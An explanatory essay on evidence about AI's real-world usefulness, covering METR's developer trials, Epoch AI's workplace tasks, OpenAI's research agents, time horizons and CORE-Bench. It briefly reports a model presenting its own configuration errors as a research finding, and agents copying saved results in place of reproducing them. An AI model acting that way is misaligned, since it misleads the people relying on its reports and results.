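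Such refusals can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. It would save 5 of the 20 hours, or 25%. If the developer is unwilling to do the first five without AI and submits only the other five, the trial will find no effect. One participant in the 2025 trial wrote that this had already happened there on a small scale. The developer had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended tasks that were hard to fit into the study.

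METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence for the size of this increase", as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. That reading is reasonable because the selection effects METR describes lower the measured benefit, so the second trial is weak evidence against a large speed-up.

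Asking people how much time they save avoids the refusals, but the 2025 trial showed how wrong the answers can be. METR (2026) ran such a survey as a cheap but flawed complement to other evidence. It asked separately about speed and the value of what people produced, because AI makes it easy to do things that nobody would otherwise have bothered with. For example, a programmer who builds a colourful dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast, but the dashboard is of little use.

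METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which all participants worked on the same task, making a script for training a language model run faster. They were randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and each had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

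Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't hold back tasks where AI helps most. The pilot also measures the gain from one model to the next when people use both for work, which is the evidence needed for the argument about progress. But it covered only one task, whose outcome could be checked with a stopwatch. A speed-up of 1.8 on that task doesn't imply a similar speed-up in deciding which script is worth writing.

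### Work that employers would accept

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand parts of his job to the models then available, and they failed every task. Epoch then built a larger collection of tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. It wrote a list of requirements for each task. Meeting all of them would mean that Epoch could safely leave the task to AI.

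In October the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues write that an employee who handed in any of these results would have had to revise it or start again. The models did better on coding and data analysis than on work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's visual style. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

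In November Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including the two that led Epoch's capability index, and none met the standard for an employee. This is good evidence that a record score on a combination of benchmarks doesn't yet mean a model can take over this kind of office work. It is weaker evidence about how fast models are improving, because a pass mark that requires everything to be right can hide steady progress, as it does when a ten-digit answer counts only if every digit is correct. The number of tasks Epoch can hand over to models could stay near zero for a long while and then rise quickly.

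Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch has partly automated this task and removed it from the collection. Removing it keeps the test useful but also holds the average down, as happens when test makers discard questions that models can answer. A record of progress has to count the removed tasks as well as the remaining ones.

An earlier generation of models did worse on paid freelance work. A comment under the article by Hong and colleagues cites the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects to the required standard, and the best agent completed 2.5%. In nearly half of the failures the work was not good enough, and in over a third it was incomplete or unusable. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so these figures are more useful as a starting point for a trend than as a description of current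 models.

### Agents inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe their own models at work on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

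OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at where the agents' performance remains uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that they complete 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. So the claim that agents can do work lasting several days is true of some tasks, but readers can infer little from it about how often agents succeed, even on work that lasts an afternoon.

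The same agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. On a METR-style curve where the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 with each doubling of task length, the coding tasks would have to be about sixteen times as long as the checks for length to explain this difference. More likely, some work is much harder for AI than other work of the same length, so a time horizon measured on one kind of task is a limited guide to performance on another.

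Naam's comparison with METR's chart supports the same conclusion. His ratios imply that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. Combined with the 46% success rate at around three hours, the OpenAI figure implies that success falls slowly as tasks get longer, with log-odds dropping by only about 0.4 each time task length doubles. Length is therefore a poor guide to which work agents can do, since they fail at many short tasks and succeed at many long ones.

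Naam takes the gap as evidence that benchmark-based forecasts are wrong. But part of the gap may exist because some tasks are impossible, a possibility he discusses in reply to critics. Employees ask for things that turn out not to exist or not to work. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and its time horizon at 80% success will be very short even if it is excellent. Benchmark makers try to remove impossible tasks, and METR drops people's failed attempts when it calculates task lengths. A fair comparison would need the success rate of OpenAI's researchers on the same requests.

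### Differences between kinds of work

In a 2025 follow-up to METR's original study, Kwa and Cheng applied its method to other fields. Time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs by looking at the screen. METR gives poor perception as one cause. Kwa also estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world, compared with about two hours for software tasks.

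On an exponential trend, a factor of 40 to 100 is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. If horizons for computer use doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run figure for software, models would take about three to three and a half years to reach the software horizons of 2025. At the faster pace since 2023, they would take about two years. The same data can be described as a hundredfold gap or a two-year lag, but the lag assumes that computer-use horizons grow as fast as software horizons have.

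Recent scores suggest that computer use is at least improving quickly. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the computer-use test, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of working speed, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and Sol took about 75. These scores can't be converted into time horizons without knowing how long the tasks take people, so they don't show how much of the gap has closed.

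### Tasks that need judgment

Benchmark gains are least certain to transfer to work whose results no program can check. METR (2026) noticed this problem while testing models for Anthropic before release. In June 2026, it gave Claude Mythos 5 its 38 hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. On a more open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most.

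METR (2026) concluded that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, was a substantial improvement on tasks that are easy to verify. It based this mainly on the model's strong performance in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on information from Anthropic. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Anthropic could review and edit the text before publication, though METR approved the final version.

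METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, also included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

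For the second task, METR probably used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a collection of more than a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. METR (2026) had included it among five tasks for testing Claude Opus 5.5 in September. People have already rated the arguments, so a program can score a model's judgment by comparing its ratings with theirs. But this treats the human raters as right, so a model that detected a flaw they had missed would lose points.

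The results of the design task are harder to interpret. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but also that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". A design even barely above the bar should be of some use, so the first statement is probably too harsh for the newest models.

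Going from clearly below to borderline above within a year is a considerable improvement. But the labels only rank performance, so they can't show whether judgment is improving faster or slower than programming. They also reflect the taste of one organisation's staff, who are experts in designing evaluations and may have higher standards than other users. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

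### CORE-Bench after its scores levelled off

A saturated benchmark can still be useful for learning about real work if testers look at more than accuracy. Researchers showed this in 2026 with CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce scientific papers' results using the papers' own code. The benchmark is closer to real work than most because the agent has to install old software and find out why it won't run.

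Once agents did well, the researchers found shortcuts that would have been hard to anticipate when agents were weaker. If a folder of code contains saved results, an agent could copy the answer from a file instead of running the program. An agent too weak to open the folder properly won't reveal this flaw, so a test can become less valid as models improve, even though nobody has changed it.

The researchers released a corrected version of the benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, and built a second set of different tasks, CORE-Bench OOD (out-of-distribution). An agent that has learned to reproduce research in general should score nearly as well on the second set, while the score of one that has adapted to the first set will drop more. This is a stricter check than new tasks of the same kind, which can miss narrow tuning.

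Even when accuracy is near its limit, researchers could still use the corrected benchmark to compare agents' efficiency and reliability, and to measure how much of a result came from the model and how much from the software around it. Suppose two agents each reproduce 90% of papers in a given run. If the first always fails on the same 10%, it reproduces the other 90% in all five of five runs, whereas if the second fails at random, it reproduces only 59% of papers in all five. A laboratory can assign a person to the papers the first agent fails on, but it has to check all of the second agent's work.

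The team also ran a small randomised experiment in which people reproduced papers with or without an agent's help. People were about twice as fast with help. The true effect is probably larger, because a fifth of the attempts without AI hit the time limit, and the study could not count the extra hours those would have taken. This is a clearer benefit than METR's trials found. People reproducing a paper usually start with unfamiliar code and have a well-defined goal. Neither was true of the experienced developers in METR's trials, who worked on their own projects.

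### Whether the gaps keep closing

Many weaknesses that sceptics once cited have disappeared. SimpleBench asks everyday questions, such as how many ice cubes remain in a hot frying pan after three minutes. Advanced high-school students get about 75%, and OpenAI's o1 got about half that score. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports that models first reached roughly human level a year and a half later. He warns, however, that developers can tune models for such tests without making them better at anything else.

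*“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) builds a general argument on cases like this. Todd writes that people who think AI improves only at mathematics and coding confuse being worse at other tasks with not improving at them. He thinks AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He argues that verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and that skills from checkable tasks carry over. He concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

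The reply is that training favours tasks a program can grade. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for each of many thousands of attempts, and judging a new research direction may take a year. Epoch AI cautions that the acceleration it found in mathematics and programming may not extend to work that is harder to check. The examples of closed gaps are also selective. Showing that a gap has closed usually requires building a test that a program can score, such as SimpleBench or OSWorld, and developers can then train for it. Gaps that nobody knows how to score are left out of the list, whether or not they are closing.

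Both sides can be right about the facts they cite. Suppose AI systems score 12 points higher in mathematics than in research judgment on some common scale, and these scores rise by 14 and 6 points a year respectively, the rates that Epoch AI measured for models with and without reasoning. Research judgment will reach today's mathematics level in two years, but it will take more than four years from now to reach next year's mathematics level. The lag therefore grows from two years to more than three, even though research judgment eventually reaches each level that mathematics has reached.

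The delay itself is the useful thing to measure, because neither a longer list of closed gaps nor a list of things that models still do badly can settle the dispute. Researchers could pick several kinds of work that differ in how easily a program can check them, and record when models first match a typical professional at each level of difficulty. A constant delay of about two years would support Todd, and a growing one would support his critics.

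For work that is hard to check, this requires human judges and old models. METR could give its evaluation-design task to the best models of 2024, 2025 and 2026, mix in designs by people, and have judges compare the designs without knowing who or what produced them. The share of comparisons that each year's models win against people would show a trend that labels like "borderline" can't. Measuring how often two judges agree would show how much of any change is noise.

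A training experiment could test Todd's claim that skills carry over. A developer could take two copies of a model, give one much more practice on mathematics and code, and have judges compare their research plans without knowing which is which. If the extra practice improves the plans, progress on checkable tasks is evidence of progress elsewhere. If it improves only the mathematics and code, we would need separate evidence for each kind of work.
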